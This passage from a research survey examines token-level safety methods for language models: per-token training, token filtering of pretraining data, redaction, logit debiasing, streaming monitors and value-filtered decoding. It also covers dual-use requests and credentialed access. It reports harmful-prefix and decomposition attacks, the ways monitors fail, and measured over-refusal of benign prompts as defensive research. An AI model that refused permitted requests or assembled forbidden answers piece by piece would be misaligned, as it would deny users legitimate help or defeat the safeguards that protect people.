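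Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a further reason. In supervised fine-tuning, the upward push on the correct token's score is 1 minus the token's current probability. A first refusal token with a probability of 0.1 gets a push of 0.9, but a later token with a probability of 0.99 gets only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that, if the base model gives every later token a probability close to 1 and the training steps are small enough, supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave those later probabilities almost unchanged.

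In their measurements, however, the models gave later tokens a probability of around 0.5, far from certainty, so the theorem is an idealisation. It also covers supervised fine-tuning, whose loss is already a sum over tokens. Splitting a loss into per-token terms therefore doesn't ensure that training affects later tokens.

### Training the later tokens

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, tried to complete safety training with a token-level penalty. They look for tokens that are more probable under the base model than under the safety-trained model, and take these as signs of incomplete safety training. This indicator is doubtful because each model's probabilities add up to 1, so if the two models differ at all, some tokens must be more probable under the base model. The tokens they found were mostly punctuation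 and formatting, and were more common at the start of responses, where safety training had changed the model most.

The method nevertheless worked fairly well. Bach and colleagues took 330 harmful prompts with harmful answers and penalised the 100 tokens that the base model favoured most at each position. They also trained the model to imitate a blend of the base and safety-trained models that exaggerated the differences between them. The table shows how often harmful openings led to harmful answers, along with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

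| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0% | 0.5% | 45.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% | 73.0 | 72.7 |

Scores on the other four capability tests changed by no more than 1.2 points on any model. The experiments didn't test for over-refusal, so it's unknown whether the training makes models refuse more benign prompts that sound alarming.

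Qi and colleagues had already got much of this benefit by changing only the data. They took 256 harmful prompts and, half the time, placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the target refusal. They mixed these with ordinary instructions paired with the model's original answers. The training reduced the success rate of attacks that begin Llama-2-7B's answer with five harmful tokens from 42.1% to 2.8%, and of those that use 40 tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. They used the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on complete refusals, so the deeper safety came from training the model on situations that its earlier training had left out.

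Training on judgements of complete responses can also affect later tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a version of DPO that trains in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues gave each response a single combined reward. Their model differed from the original throughout its responses to safety prompts, but very little on general prompts.

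### Training only the tokens that decide

The influence of the opening tokens can also be useful. In *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model first assesses what the user wants, then writes "comply" or "refuse", and only then replies. One version of the reward depends only on whether the decision was right for that conversation, as long as a reply follows. Ma and colleagues could therefore apply the same kind of reward either to every token of the final turn or only to the tokens up to the decision.

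This experiment comes closer than SafeSteer's ablation to isolating the effect of training fewer tokens, and it also measures over-refusal. Training only the tokens up to the decision made Llama-3.1-8B more resistant to multi-turn attacks and left the quality of its answers unchanged, but moderately increased over-refusal. Confining the update therefore shifted the balance between safety and over-refusal in this experiment but did not remove the trade-off.

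Training on every token had already made the model much more cautious. With the rule-based reward, its average safety score rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, while its refusal rate on XSTest's benign prompts rose from 10.0% to 20.4%. Its average on six capability tests barely changed, from 66.3 to 66.8. Those tests bypassed the chat format in which the model makes its decisions, so they couldn't have detected the extra refusals.

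Token-level losses can also protect safety while a developer trains a model for something else. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens and only weakly penalised changes to later ones, the rate rose to 4.6%. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model's accuracy was 37.4% with this constraint and 41.7% without it, though a Gemma model lost no accuracy. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects safety-related tokens by comparing a safety-trained model with its base model, and constrains those tokens more strongly than the rest. It reports low attack success rates and task accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. A local constraint suits this use because the new task has little to do with how the model begins a refusal.

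### Filtering tokens out of the pretraining data

Developers can also remove dangerous information from the pretraining data, before safety training begins. Filters usually keep or discard whole documents, which creates a problem similar to refusing a whole answer because of one bad sentence. If an article on indoor farming contains a single passage about dangerous bacteria, the filter must either keep that passage or discard the whole article.

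Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtering individual tokens with filtering whole documents. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge, and biology for the related knowledge they wanted to keep. A classifier rated how medical each token was. In one version, they excluded the medical tokens from the loss. In another, they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder so that the model never saw them.

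In the experiments on models with 521 million parameters, the share of text removed ranged from 3% to 50%. When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, filtering tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did. The gap grew in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match the medical performance of the model trained with placeholders in place of filtered tokens, compared with about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. The token-filtered models lost a little knowledge of biology and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

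Token filtering also helped with over-refusal. Rathi and Radford trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary instructions. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary instructions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model can easily learn to distinguish tokens it has been trained on from tokens it hasn't.

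Some independent evidence supports the idea that a few tokens carry much of the dangerous knowledge. *Bergson* (2026) reports that, in a small fine-tuning experiment on biosecurity text, removing the most influential tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing random tokens. This comparison does not include removing whole documents.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested both kinds of filter on models of up to 1 billion parameters, again using medicine and biology. It also tested suppression, which combines document filtering with periodic training that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The table shows results for the largest model. Higher loss means the model assigns lower probability to the right answers, and the last column shows how much medical text the model had to be trained on to match the unfiltered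 model's performance on such text.

| Method | Added medical loss | Added biology loss | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Both filters removed about 20% of the text. Token filtering did more than twice as much damage to medicine as the other filter, but also more than twice as much to biology, so its advantage is less obvious here than in Rathi and Radford's comparison at equal medical loss. Compared with token filtering, suppressing whole documents did more damage to medicine and less to biology, and was about nine times as hard to undo, but it added slightly more loss on general subjects (0.16 against 0.12).

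## Redacting or correcting tokens during generation

A developer can also leave the model's parameters alone and change the text as the model writes it. This avoids damaging skills through shared parameters, but it can still make the model less useful if the method changes harmless text. HiddenGuard is one such system. Others subtract a bias towards refusing, stop dangerous responses early or reject tokens that are likely to lead to harm.

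### How HiddenGuard chooses what to redact

HiddenGuard has two parts, which both read the model's hidden states, the numbers that a layer computes for each token. A detector looks at the whole context, meaning the prompt and the answer so far, and gives it a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The router then gives each token $j$ a harmfulness score $r_j$, taking its neighbours into account. The system redacts a token only if both scores exceed their thresholds:

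$$s > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad r_j > \xi$$

If both thresholds are 0.5, a token that scores 0.9 stays in a cookery answer whose context scores 0.1 but is removed from an answer whose context scores 0.8.

The detector makes Mei and colleagues' remedy for global optimisation partly global. They include it because, they argue, rating tokens separately misses how words combine within a sentence, which leads to both false alarms and missed harm.

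HiddenGuard shows the user a redaction mark but adds the original token to the context, so the model continues as if nothing had been redacted. This keeps the later text coherent, but the model also finishes any dangerous answer it has begun, so safety depends on the router catching every harmful part.

The router's formula uses neighbouring tokens on both sides of a token, but the later ones don't exist yet when the model generates that token. A live system would have to delay some of its output or leave out the later tokens. The preprint's step-by-step procedure gives the router only the current token's state.

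### HiddenGuard's results

Mei and colleagues trained the system on 3,994 harmful texts, in which GPT-4o had marked the harmful passages, and an equal number of harmless ones. They tested it on three models. Precision is the share of redacted material that was harmful, recall is the share of harmful material that the router redacted, and F1 combines the two. The strict criterion requires the router to redact all of a harmful passage, while the looser one requires only 90%, because volunteers judged what remained to be sufficiently harmless. The attack success rates are averages over plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack. MMLU-Pro is a test of knowledge and reasoning.

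| Measure | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict precision | 0.880 | 0.854 | 0.930 |
| Strict recall | 0.877 | 0.867 | 0.869 |
| Strict F1 | 0.879 | 0.860 | 0.849 |
| Looser F1 | 0.907 | 0.901 | 0.963 |
| Attack success, original model | 25.7% | 27.9% | 70.9% |
| Attack success, HiddenGuard | 2.1% | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, original model | 19.2 | 41.0 | 30.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, HiddenGuard | 19.0 | 39.6 | 30.2 |

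One of Mistral's strict scores must be wrong. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it must lie between them, but the reported F1 of 0.849 is lower than both. The printed precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.898. The abstract's figure of over 90% holds only under the looser criterion.

The detector seems to matter more than the router. In an ablation, removing the detector lowered F1 from 0.86 to 0.65, while removing the router lowered it to 0.77, though the ablation's labels are a little ambiguous.

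Attack success falls sharply on all three models, but Mei and colleagues report no attack tailored to HiddenGuard. Oddly, with HiddenGuard on Mistral, plain harmful requests succeeded 15.2% of the time, more often than any of the four attacks.

HiddenGuard doesn't change the model or its context, so the small MMLU-Pro losses help show how often it redacts harmless text. If the model wrote the same text with and without HiddenGuard, a right answer could become wrong only when HiddenGuard redacted something harmless. Llama 3's loss of 1.4 points would then mean that redaction made about one in 29 of its right answers wrong, on exam questions that should rarely trigger a safety system.

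### What the tests leave out

Mei and colleagues illustrate the advantage of redaction over refusal with the example of a user who wants help with a "killer slideshow" that will "knock the audience dead". But they don't report how HiddenGuard performs on benign prompts that sound alarming, and they used XSTest for training instead of testing. They also don't measure how much of a mixed answer remains after redaction, or whether people can use what is left.

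A more basic limitation is that HiddenGuard can only remove text the model writes. If the model refuses to help with the slideshow, HiddenGuard passes the refusal on, so it can't reduce over-refusal in the underlying model. All three models in these tests had already been through some kind of safety training. To replace refusals with redactions, a developer would have to apply HiddenGuard to a model that answers nearly everything.

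Mistral comes closest to such a model, since it complied with 60.1% of plain harmful requests on its own. HiddenGuard reduced this to 15.2%, but the two Llama models complied with only 10.2% and 13.4% without HiddenGuard. For plain requests, redaction on a permissive model was therefore somewhat less safe than ordinary refusal training on a different model.

### Subtracting a general tendency to refuse

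Unlike redacting a model's output, correcting its probabilities can recover an answer that the model would have refused. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, noticed that strongly safety-trained models sometimes refused harmless prompts, often with openings such as "I'm sorry". They suspected that training had raised the logits of these tokens (the scores that a model converts into probabilities) regardless of the prompt.

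To check, they made 500 prompts and partial answers out of random tokens. For each of the first 20 positions in an answer, they calculated how much safety training had changed every token's score on average:

$$b_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{random } x,\,y}\big[f_{\text{safe}}(x, y_{<i}) - f_{\text{ref}}(x, y_{<i})\big]$$

Random text contains no dangerous requests, so there is no safety reason for training to favour refusals there. Yet the scores of refusal tokens rose much more than those of other tokens, and the rise was larger when the KL penalty was weaker. Removing nearly 2,000 training examples that began with refusal words didn't eliminate the bias. Tran and colleagues' remedy, which needs no further training, is to subtract $b_i$ from the scores at each of the first 20 positions before the model picks a token.

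The two-weight model from earlier shows why this can help. Training on the harmful prompt also raises $w_1$, the general reluctance to answer. If training continues from $(-2, 0)$ to $(2, 4)$, the model refuses the benign prompt 88% of the time and the harmful one more than 99% of the time. A prompt with no dangerous content shows that $w_1$ has risen by 4. Subtracting 4 from every refusal score lowers benign refusals back to 12% and harmful refusals to 88%.

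The same correction would work badly after less training. At $(0, 2)$, it would also return refusals of benign requests to 12%, but refusals of harmful requests would fall from 88% to 50%. So a developer who plans to subtract the bias should train more first.

Tran and colleagues trained a copy of Alpaca-7B hard for safety, applying DPO first for helpfulness and then for safety, with a weak KL penalty in the second stage. Subtracting the bias raised the model's win rate against the original from 0.59 to 0.67, with GPT-4 as the judge, while safety stayed high. Refusals fell more markedly than helpfulness rose, because some answers lost their apologetic opening but remained unhelpful. The helpfulness prompts came from AlpacaEval, so they did not test borderline requests.

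The bias is good evidence for Mei and colleagues' view that whole-response training can make a model cautious in every context, but it doesn't show that giving each response one score is the cause. Interference between prompts is a more likely cause, because the exact optimum under a KL penalty has no such bias on prompts where every response is equally safe. Tran and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to preference data on a limited range of topics, and their remedy keeps DPO's whole-response loss.

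### How false alarms add up

A system that makes a decision at every token has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags each harmless token with probability $q$, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

The table applies this to a harmless answer of 500 tokens. The last column is for a system that waits for four flagged tokens before it acts.

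| False alarms per token | At least one in 500 tokens | At least four in 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 5% | almost 0% |

A system with 99.9% accuracy per token would still interfere with two in five harmless answers. To interfere with only 1% of them, it could wrongly flag no more than about one token in 50,000.

Waiting for several flags greatly reduces false alarms if false flags are independent, but real ones probably cluster. A sentence about drug doses, for example, may contain several words that look suspicious. Suppose false flags come in blocks of five neighbouring tokens, still at a rate of 0.1% per token. The 500-token answer then has 100 blocks, and the chance of a false alarm is about 10%. Waiting for four flags doesn't lower that chance, because any block that triggers one flag triggers five.

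HiddenGuard's detector protects harmless answers better. If it wrongly turns on redaction mode in 1% of them, a router that errs on 1% of tokens can damage only those answers, instead of nearly all of them. But the detector doesn't protect the harmless parts of answers that also contain harmful material, because redaction mode should be on for those answers.

### Stopping a response early

The accumulation also occurs in experiments. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues built a monitor that checks a language model's response during generation and ends it after flagging a set number of tokens, four in their main tests. The decision is based on individual tokens, but its effect is global because the user loses everything after that point.

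They trained the monitor on FineHarm, their collection of 29,000 prompts and responses with a label for every word. They also trained it to classify complete responses, with an extra penalty if it classified a response as harmful but none of its tokens as harmful. Without the training on complete responses, the largest monitor missed 18.6% of harmful responses instead of 2.8%.

The table compares this monitor with an ordinary classifier of the same size (7 billion parameters) trained on complete responses. In the second row, the classifier reclassified the unfinished response after each token.

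| Detector | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, complete response | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| Same classifier, token by token | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| Streaming monitor | 2.3% | 2.8% |

Applied token by token, the classifier flagged more than a third of harmless responses, even though a flag required ten tokens with scores of at least 0.9. Training it to handle unfinished text removed most of these false alarms. On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a response.

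However, the monitor wasn't more accurate than the best whole-response classifier. A version with 1.5 billion parameters flagged 1.9% of harmless responses and missed 1.7% of harmful ones, so the monitor's advantage is speed. It also did much worse on unfamiliar data, missing 57% of harmful examples on ToxicChat. On ToxiGen, it flagged 25% of harmless examples and missed 31% of harmful ones.

Li and colleagues then tested the monitor in training, using the same preference pairs to train an uncensored Llama model in two ways. One was ordinary DPO, whose loss is computed over the whole response. The other multiplied the downward push on each token of the rejected answer by the monitor's score for that token, so it mostly lowered the probability of tokens that the monitor scored as harmful.

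GPT-4.1 rated the results from 1 to 10. Average harmlessness over eight categories rose from 3.3 to 3.5 with DPO and to 4.2 with the token-level version. Helpfulness fell from 6.86 to 5.61 with DPO and to 5.42 with the token-level version. Targeting harmful tokens therefore made the model somewhat safer but did not reduce the loss of helpfulness. The safety gain is uncertain because most of it came from one category, emotional harm, and the two runs used different KL penalties.

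### Rejecting tokens that lead to harm

A filter doesn't have to decide whether a token is harmful in itself. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, ask how likely the finished response is to be safe if the model continues from that token:

$$V_t = P(\text{the complete response is safe} \mid x, y_{\le t})$$

The model proposes a token, and the filter accepts it if its value $V_t$ is at least a threshold $c$. Otherwise, the model draws another. If every candidate in a batch fails, the filter takes the one with the highest value. In the answer about household chemicals, the first word of the sentence on toxic gas would have a low value, so the filter would reject it. The model might then end the answer after nine sound sentences, with no gaps in the text.

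The information about safety comes from a language model that labels complete responses as safe or unsafe. A small network then learns to predict these labels from the hidden states of unfinished responses.

Einbinder and colleagues also prove a limit on false alarms that doesn't grow with the length of the response. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's answer to a prompt is safe without any filter. Among answers that would have been safe, the share in which the value ever drops below $c$ is at most

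$$\frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.9, so the odds of an unsafe ending start at 1 to 9. For the value to fall to 0.5, the odds must rise ninefold, to 1 to 1. Among answers that end safely, the expected odds at the next step equal the current odds. A quantity with this property that can't go below zero has at most a 1 in 9 chance of ever growing ninefold. The filter with a threshold of 0.5 therefore interferes with at most 11% of safe answers, whether they have 50 tokens or 5,000. A threshold of 0.2 lowers the limit to 2.8%.

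The guarantee is weaker for risky prompts. If only half the model's answers are safe, the limit at a threshold of 0.5 is 100%, which rules nothing out. The guarantee also requires exact values, which the small network only estimates. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold with a separate sample of safe responses, and report that the rate of false interventions stayed close to their target.

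Large gains in safety required many interventions. The table shows one set of tests on prompts from three datasets. The second column is the share of safe answers that the filter could change.

| Dataset | Permitted false interventions | Harmless before | Harmless after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 45% | 84% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 76% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 65% | 86% | 92.5% |

A false alarm here only makes the model choose another word, and the new answer may be just as good, so these rates are more tolerable than they would be if every false alarm ended the response. In Einbinder and colleagues' tests, the filter matched or beat other decoding methods on the balance of safety and helpfulness, and its answers stayed closer to the original model's. The safety scores may be slightly inflated, since the same Llama model labelled the training data and judged the results.

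### Whether harm lies in separate tokens

Redaction requires a stronger assumption than the value filter does, namely that someone can remove the harmful tokens and leave the rest useful. The work on FineHarm gives some reason to doubt this. Li and colleagues first tried two ways of finding harmful words. One marked words to which an uncensored model gave a much higher probability than a safety-trained model did. The other asked GPT-4o-mini to make each response harmless by deleting words. They checked the results by hand and found neither method reliable.

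They also trained a small monitor on each set of labels and gave it a score out of 100 for how well it judged responses. The two methods scored 89.9 and 92.8, while labelling every word of a harmful response as harmful scored 95.4. The labels they finally chose scored 97.9. These token labels are close to sentence labels, because a language model marks harmful sentences and every content word in them, such as a noun or a verb, counts as harmful.

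*RedacBench* tests the assumption more directly by comparing masking, which deletes sensitive words, with rewriting. Its 514 emails and essays come with rules about what is confidential, and a language model checks which statements a reader could still infer afterwards. The table shows the percentage of sensitive statements removed, then the percentage of other statements kept, both rounded to whole numbers.

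| Model | Masking | Rewriting once | Rewriting twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 / 80 | 72 / 49 | 77 / 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45 / 78 | 60 / 69 | 69 / 56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52 / 73 | 64 / 59 | 76 / 44 |

None of the eleven models removed much more than half of the sensitive statements by masking, and GPT-5 did no better than far smaller models. The limit therefore seems to come from deleting words rather than from how well a model finds them, since readers can often infer a missing fact from the surrounding text.

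Rewriting removed more sensitive information than masking, but it also lost more of the other information. At similar levels of security, the two methods kept about the same amount of other information. For example, Qwen3-4B's masking almost matched a single rewrite by GPT-5-nano (52 / 72). Masking looks like a reasonable choice for modest security, but it can't reach the higher levels.

In a further experiment, closer to live generation, GPT-4.1-nano rewrote each text piece by piece without seeing what came next. It removed 55.2% of sensitive statements, compared with 64.1% when it saw the whole text, though it kept more of the rest (60.9% against 52.6%). Some of the difference arose because the model removed less overall, but it also missed details that only later sentences made sensitive. A token-level system has even less context, because it must decide before the current sentence is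 complete.

*Align in Depth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports, in the version published at the security conference NDSS in 2026, that models' hidden states for safe and harmful responses become harder to tell apart as generation proceeds. Zhang and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a harmful answer should become easier to recognise as it gets longer. HiddenGuard reads such states, so it may be least reliable late in a long answer, but Mei and colleagues don't report its accuracy by position.

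The problem may not be permanent, because training can keep the hidden states apart. Zhang and colleagues' method, DeepAlign, rewrites each harmful question as a harmless one and has a model answer it. It then trains the model so that its hidden states on the harmful answer move towards those on the harmless one. This cut the success rates of nine attacks to near zero, lowered the error rate on difficult benign prompts by up to 3.5%, and reduced performance on standard tasks by less than 1%. But DeepAlign changes the model's parameters, which HiddenGuard was designed to avoid.

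## Requests whose useful answer is also the harmful one

Whole-response rewards and token filters both depend on a difference between harmful and harmless text. With a dual-use request there may be no such difference, because the same answer can help one reader protect a computer network and another attack one. Some loss of utility is then unavoidable, however training scores responses.

### One hundred identical requests

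Suppose that 100 people ask a model the same question about a weakness in some network software. Of these, 95 want to protect their own systems and 5 want to break into other people's. Suppose also that a full answer is worth 1 unit to each legitimate user, while a general explanation is worth 0.6 units and limits each harmful user to a fifth of the harm they would do with a full answer. The table shows total benefit minus total harm for different amounts of harm that each harmful user would do with a full answer.

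| Response | Benefit | Net, harm of 5 each | Net, harm of 30 each | Net, harm of 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 95 | 70 | −55 | −405 |
| General explanation | 57 | 52 | 27 | −43 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full answer is best when the harm is small, the general explanation when it is moderate, and the refusal when it is severe. In the moderate case, the general explanation still allows 30 units of harm and gives legitimate users 38 fewer units of benefit than a full answer would. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that any system that decides from content alone will allow some harm and deny some legitimate users help, wherever it draws the line.

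No training loss can avoid this. A model's distribution of responses depends only on the text it receives, so it is the same for all 100 people. A token-level loss can change that distribution but can't give the two groups different ones. A redaction system would also remove the same words for everyone. The service could answer a random 60% of the requests in full, but that would give legitimate users the same 57 units as the general explanation and let through three times as much harm.

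A perfect judge of responses doesn't solve the problem either, because it can't tell which five users will do harm. If each of them would do 30 units of harm, the judge could calculate only that a full answer does 1.5 units of harm per request on average. Correct scores leave the optimal model's answers to benign prompts unchanged, but here the correct score for a full answer is worse than the score for a refusal.

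Developers can still choose well among the available responses. Safe-completion training aims for something like the general explanation, and good redaction might also produce it. In the moderate case, giving that explanation would turn a net loss of 55 into a net gain of 27.

### The least help that attackers can get

A service could ask people why they want to know, but a harmful user can copy a legitimate user's explanation. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (July 2026) analyses this situation as a game in which attackers can imitate both a benign request and the conversation leading up to it. It derives a lower bound on the help attackers can get in the worst case if the service keeps its answers useful.

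The paper concludes that useful capability, reliable safety and open access can't coexist. Roughly, a service can't give useful answers to dual-use requests, firmly limit what attackers gain and let people in without requiring evidence that is hard to copy, all at once. It can do any two of these. For example, refusing every dual-use request is safe and open but not useful.

A simple version of the argument takes only a few lines. For a single dual-use task, let $c$ be the context, meaning everything the service can see before it answers. Let $B(c)$ be how much the service's responses in that context help a legitimate user on average, and $M(c)$ how much they help an attacker, both from 0 to 1. Legitimate users arrive with contexts drawn from some distribution $D$, and the developer wants $B(c)$ to average at least $U$ over them. Finally, let $F(U)$ be the least help to attackers under any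 mix of responses that is at least that useful. Then

$$\max_c M(c) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\big[M(c)\big] \;\ge\; F(U)$$

The middle term is what an attacker gets by copying a randomly chosen legitimate user. Together, the responses to legitimate users form a mix with a usefulness of at least $U$, so they help the attacker by at least $F(U)$. The left-hand term is what an attacker gets by copying the context that works best, which can't be less than the average. The service can reach this lower bound exactly by ignoring the context and always using the best mix.

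In the example with 100 requests, we can measure help to attackers as the share of the full harm that a response makes possible. If legitimate users must get at least 0.6 of the full benefit, the minimum help to attackers is 0.2, because the service can give everyone the general explanation. If legitimate users must get at least 0.8, the service has to give full answers half the time and the general explanation the other half, which raises the minimum to 0.6. If they must get the full benefit, the minimum is 1.

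Without the general explanation, the floor at a usefulness of 0.6 would be 0.6 instead of 0.2. Better partial answers can therefore lower the floor a lot, but it reaches zero only if some response is useful enough for legitimate users and no help to attackers.

These figures also apply only to a single request. If a service answers half of all requests at random, an attacker who asks four times has a 94% chance of at least one answer.

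### What a credential changes

The bound doesn't apply when the service checks a credential, because an attacker who copies every word of a legitimate request still doesn't have the credential. Suppose that 80% of the legitimate users in the example can get one, but only 2% of the harmful users can. If the service answers holders in full and refuses everyone else, legitimate users gain 76 units. If each harmful user who gets an answer causes 30 units of harm, the expected harm is 3 units. The net gain is then 73 units, compared with 27 for giving everyone the general explanation.

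A weaker credential would still help if holding it predicts what people will do with the answer. According to the July 2026 paper, removing the floor completely requires a stronger condition. Here, that would mean nobody who intends harm can get or borrow a credential. Even then, someone who got one honestly might misuse the answers later.

The 19 legitimate users without a credential get nothing. Harmful users were 5% of the original group but are about 21% of those without credentials. At a harm of 30, giving this group the general explanation would produce 11 units of benefit and 29 of harm. So a developer who introduces credentials may have good reason to become stricter with users who lack them.

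Wybitul proposes a system of this kind. It would sort the model's outputs into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and check whether the user has the credentials for that category. Everyday content would need no verification, while high-risk content would require proof of institutional affiliation. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests. Wybitul acknowledges that it would reduce privacy, make access unequal and add friction when it puts harmless content in a restricted category.

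### Trusted access in 2026

Developers have begun to do something similar for cybersecurity. In its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four classes. It intends to block prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, for everyone, and to allow benign ones, such as debugging. The other two classes, low-risk and high-risk dual-use requests, fall between these. The high-risk class includes tests in which professionals break into a client's systems with permission. Anthropic observes that legitimate and harmful work of this kind differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. It expected to block such requests on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it could trust.

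As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offered verified users three levels of access to several other Claude models.

| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems | Organisations | 75 |
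| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals must show a government-issued photo ID, and organisations must provide their business registration. Applicants for Red Team Access also need evidence such as professional certifications or a record of published security work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain prohibited at every level.

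Many of the other rules make the credential harder to copy. A stolen password or access key would let an attacker use somebody else's verified status, so participants have to replace their access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, even the lowest level will require phishing-resistant login and prohibit long-lived keys. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI has also required individual members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to log in with a key tied to a physical device since September 1, 2026. Those who don't comply return to the standard level of access.

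These programmes have the drawbacks that Wybitul expected. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data, though some organisations have exemptions. Approval should take about two days for Defense Access. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but approval was taking longer in October because of high demand. The safeguards may still block approved users from doing permitted work. The companies also don't treat verification as a complete solution. On *Request Daybreak Access*, a page for vetted security professionals, OpenAI states that it doesn't expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse.

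### Harmless answers that add up

So far, each request has had one answer that is both useful and harmful. Harm can also come from several answers that are individually permissible. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this by how much a person's confidence in a forbidden answer grows. If the person gives the correct answer a probability of $p_0$ before using the model and $p_1$ afterwards, the leakage is

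$$p_1 \log_2 \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

I measure leakage in bits, using base-2 logarithms. Raising the probability a person assigns to a forbidden answer from 0.1 to 0.9 leaks about 2.9 bits. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.009 is also a ninefold increase, but leaks only about 0.03 bits, since the person still has almost no idea what the answer is. When there are several forbidden answers, Glukhov and colleagues add up the leakage for each and average the total over the model's possible responses.

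They call a safeguard an information censorship mechanism if it keeps this average below a limit $\epsilon$, whatever the person asks and whatever they believed beforehand, within a specified range. Even if every single answer respects the limit, the total over $k$ answers can be larger:

$$\text{total leakage} \;\le\; k\epsilon + \text{dependence between the answers}$$

The second term is needed because answers that leak nothing individually can reveal a secret together. Suppose the secret is the last digit of the sum of two random digits, and each of two answers gives one of those digits. Either answer alone leaves all ten possible secrets equally likely, so it leaks nothing, but someone with both answers can work out the secret. The total leakage is about 3.3 bits, all of it from the second term.

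Redaction can't prevent this by finding harmful tokens, because there aren't any. A perfect token classifier would pass both digits, especially if the person asked for them in separate conversations. To protect the secret, the service would have to withhold one of the digits from everyone, including people who need only that digit for something harmless. A judge that evaluates whole responses one at a time has the same problem.

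A service would be better placed if it could connect the two requests. But Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a service can't reliably connect a persistent attacker's requests while rarely blocking legitimate users, unless it has extra evidence or controls, such as reliably linked identities.

### What the leakage limit costs legitimate users

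Glukhov and colleagues' first defence is deliberately simple. The service returns the model's answer with probability $t$ and an empty answer otherwise, with

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\text{leakage from the most revealing question}},\, 1\right)$$

If the most revealing question would leak 2 bits and the limit is 0.1 bits, $t$ is 5%, so legitimate users keep 5% of the original utility wherever the service uses this mechanism. To keep ten independent answers within 0.1 bits in total, the service could allow only 0.01 bits each, which leaves 0.5% of the utility.

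Much of this loss of usefulness comes from the mechanism rather than the limit. Because $t$ depends on the most revealing question anyone could ask, even a question about bread would get an empty answer 95% of the time. The service could instead set $t$ separately for each question. Leakage falls in proportion to $t$, so this version would still keep each individual answer within the limit, and it would always answer questions whose answers leak nothing.

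Their more general theorem applies to any mechanism that respects the limit. It concerns a legitimate user who wants to learn the answer to some question of their own:

$$\text{user's gain} \;\le\; \epsilon + H(\text{user's answer} \mid \text{forbidden answer}) + I_{\text{permitted}}$$

The term $H$ measures how uncertain the answer to the user's question would remain for someone who already knew the answer to the forbidden question. The last term is information that makes permitted answers to the forbidden question more credible. The inequality holds for every forbidden question, so the one most closely related to the user's question usually sets the limit.

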